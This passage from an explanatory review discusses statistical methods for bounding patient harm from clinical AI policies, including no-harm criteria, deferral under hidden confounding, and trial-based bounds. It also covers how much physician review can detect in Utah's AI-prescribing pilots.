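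*Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) divides patients into four groups according to how they would do with and without treatment. The no-harm criterion forbids treating anyone who would do well without treatment and badly with it. A rule based on average effects counts only the net gain, so it ranks a treatment that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% (a net gain of 20 points) above one that helps 15% and harms nobody (15 points).

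Since no one can tell which patients are harmed, Li, Zheng and colleagues control an upper bound on their share. The bounds are those given earlier for readings, with recovery replacing a correct reading. If 80% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones recover in a randomised trial, treatment harms at most $\min(0.6, 0.2)=20\%$ of patients. The bound falls to $0.6\times0.2=12\%$ if recovery with treatment and recovery without it are not negatively correlated among patients with the same recorded data. The product is smoother than the minimum, which makes it easier to train a policy that keeps the bound low.

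The paper's example shows how much the bound depends on the assumption about correlation. If a treatment helps 50% of patients and harms 30%, the other 20% would have the same outcome either way, so the outcomes with and without treatment must be negatively correlated. The product formula would then give a bound of at most 16% on the share of patients harmed, when the true share is 30%.

### Learning from old decisions

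Both bounds also assume that, among patients with the same recorded data, treatment was as good as random. This holds in a randomized trial but might not hold in a hospital's log. For example, doctors may have treated the patients who looked stronger without recording how strong each patient looked, a problem called unobserved confounding.

Two recent methods handle hidden information with the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how much that information could have influenced the doctors. For patients of kind $x$, the recorded data give the odds that a doctor chose treatment. The model assumes that knowing the hidden information would change those odds by a factor of at most $\Lambda$. If doctors treated half of such patients and $\Lambda$ is 2, the chance of treatment for any one of them was between 1/3 and 2/3.

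Suppose the recovery rates of 80% and 60% come from such a log instead of a trial. The recovery rates that would result from treating everyone or no one are then:

| $\Lambda$ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% to 85% | 45% to 70% |
| 3 | 60% to 87% | 40% to 73% |

At $\Lambda=2$ the ranges meet at a single point, so treatment is at least as good. At $\Lambda=3$ they overlap, and we can no longer tell from the log which option is better.

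Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, use this overlap to decide when to defer. They train the model to defer with higher probability the more the two ranges overlap. When it doesn't defer, the positions and widths of the ranges determine how strongly it favours each action. They also assume that the doctor who receives the deferred case made the decisions in the log and will decide as before.

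Given that assumption, the value of deferring is known exactly. In the example, half of the patients had a recovery rate of 80% and half had a rate of 60%, so the doctors' overall rate is 70%. At $\Lambda=3$, treating everyone could be up to 10 points worse than deferring or up to 17 points better. The overlap shows that the model can't determine which treatment is better, but it doesn't show that the doctor can. So, like Chow's rule, a rule based on overlap can defer a case without evidence that the human will do better.

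*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) applies the same sensitivity model to deferral and adds a version that assigns cases among several people with different expertise. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, this method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all reweightings of the log that $\Lambda$ permits, and those weights can make it unstable. They report that their own method finds better policies than earlier methods, but on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. Both methods require someone to choose $\Lambda$, and the log can't show whether 2 or 3 is the right value. Both also aim to improve the average outcome, so neither limits how many patients end up worse off.

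### A new model and an old trial

A trial removes the confounding, but hospitals update their models more often than they can run trials. Zhang and colleagues use a finished trial to bound the average outcome under a model the trial did not include. The bounds require the new model's predictions for the trial's patients and each patient's true diagnosis, which the predictions must not have influenced.

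In Zhang and colleagues' example, a patient has pneumonia. The new model predicts pneumonia, and its precision on such patients is 0.7. Two models in the trial, with precisions of 0.8 and 0.9, also predicted pneumonia, while a third predicted bronchitis. Zhang and colleagues assume that correct predictions never lead to worse outcomes than wrong ones, so the patient would do at least as well with the new model as with the third. They also assume that doctors follow a model more readily when it has a better record on similar patients, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. The patient would therefore do no better with the new model than with the one whose precision is 0.8. If 85% of such patients survived with the third model and 92% with the 0.8 model, the survival rate with the new model would be between 85% and 92%. Where neither assumption applies, they use the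 lowest or highest possible outcome as the bound.

The method treats deferral as a "neutral prediction". It assumes that when the new model defers, the doctor acts as if there were no model, so outcomes in the trial's control group show what would happen. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments after a deferral than without AI, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. An auditor can partly check it with the trial data. If two of the trial's models deferred on the same patients and those patients did better with one model than with the other, the assumption is false. An auditor can also drop the assumption and accept wider bounds. The method bounds the average outcome, not the share of patients harmed, and so far the evidence for it is a simulation based partly on real data.

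### Review by case count in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how physician review becomes less strict over three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and human clinicians handle severe acne.

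Suppose first that the reviewers recognise every harmful prescription and find none. The exact binomial bound then gives the harm rates that each stage can rule out. The size of the weekly sample here, 20, is only an illustration:

| Reviews with no harm found | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of finding none if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
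| 20 (one week) | Above 13.9% | 67% | 90% |
| 100 (first stage) | Above 3.0% | 13% | 61% |
| 500 (second stage) | Above 0.6% | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| 800 (40 weeks of 20) | Above 0.4% | Under 0.01% | 2% |

Clean reviews of the first 100 patients can't rule out a harm rate of 2%. Clean reviews of the next 500 can, but a rate of 0.5% remains possible. If the 500 include the first 100, the second stage adds only 400 reviews, which on their own rule out rates above 0.75%. A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not appear, and ruling it out would take about 30,000 clean reviews.

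Pooling the weekly samples assumes that the harm rate stays constant. If an update to the system raised the rate from zero to 2%, reviewers who checked 20 prescriptions a week would need about eight weeks for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful case. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 160 patients would have been harmed by then.

Reviewers will probably question some prescriptions. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so they may have disagreed with up to 4%. At that rate, reviewers would question 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and 20 of the next 500. Some of these disagreements would reflect only the reviewers' preferences. If all 20 counted as harm, the 500 reviews would rule out only harm rates above about 5.8%.

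Two other pilots in the state have different review rules. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and 99% on the next 1,000 before it can move to sampling. It can pass the first stage with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A sample that grows with the number of prescriptions catches a sudden problem sooner than a fixed weekly number would. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides on Doctronic's early data, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally carried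 mild risks.

Agreement still doesn't measure harm directly. A reviewer who sees the system's prescription first may approve a treatment that they would not have chosen. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful prescriptions, 500 reviews that find no harm rule out harm rates above 1.2% instead of 0.6%. A review soon after the prescription is also too early to show whether the treatment worked. A physician's decision is only one possible baseline, since the company wants to reach people who would otherwise go untreated.

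A double-decision sample would address the first of these problems. For a random set of patients, a physician would see the same photographs and answers as the system and prescribe without knowing its choice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with the company, lets approved outside auditors receive de-identified data on individual patients for statistical validation. With 149 patients in the sample, the auditors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful prescription if the harm rate were 2%.
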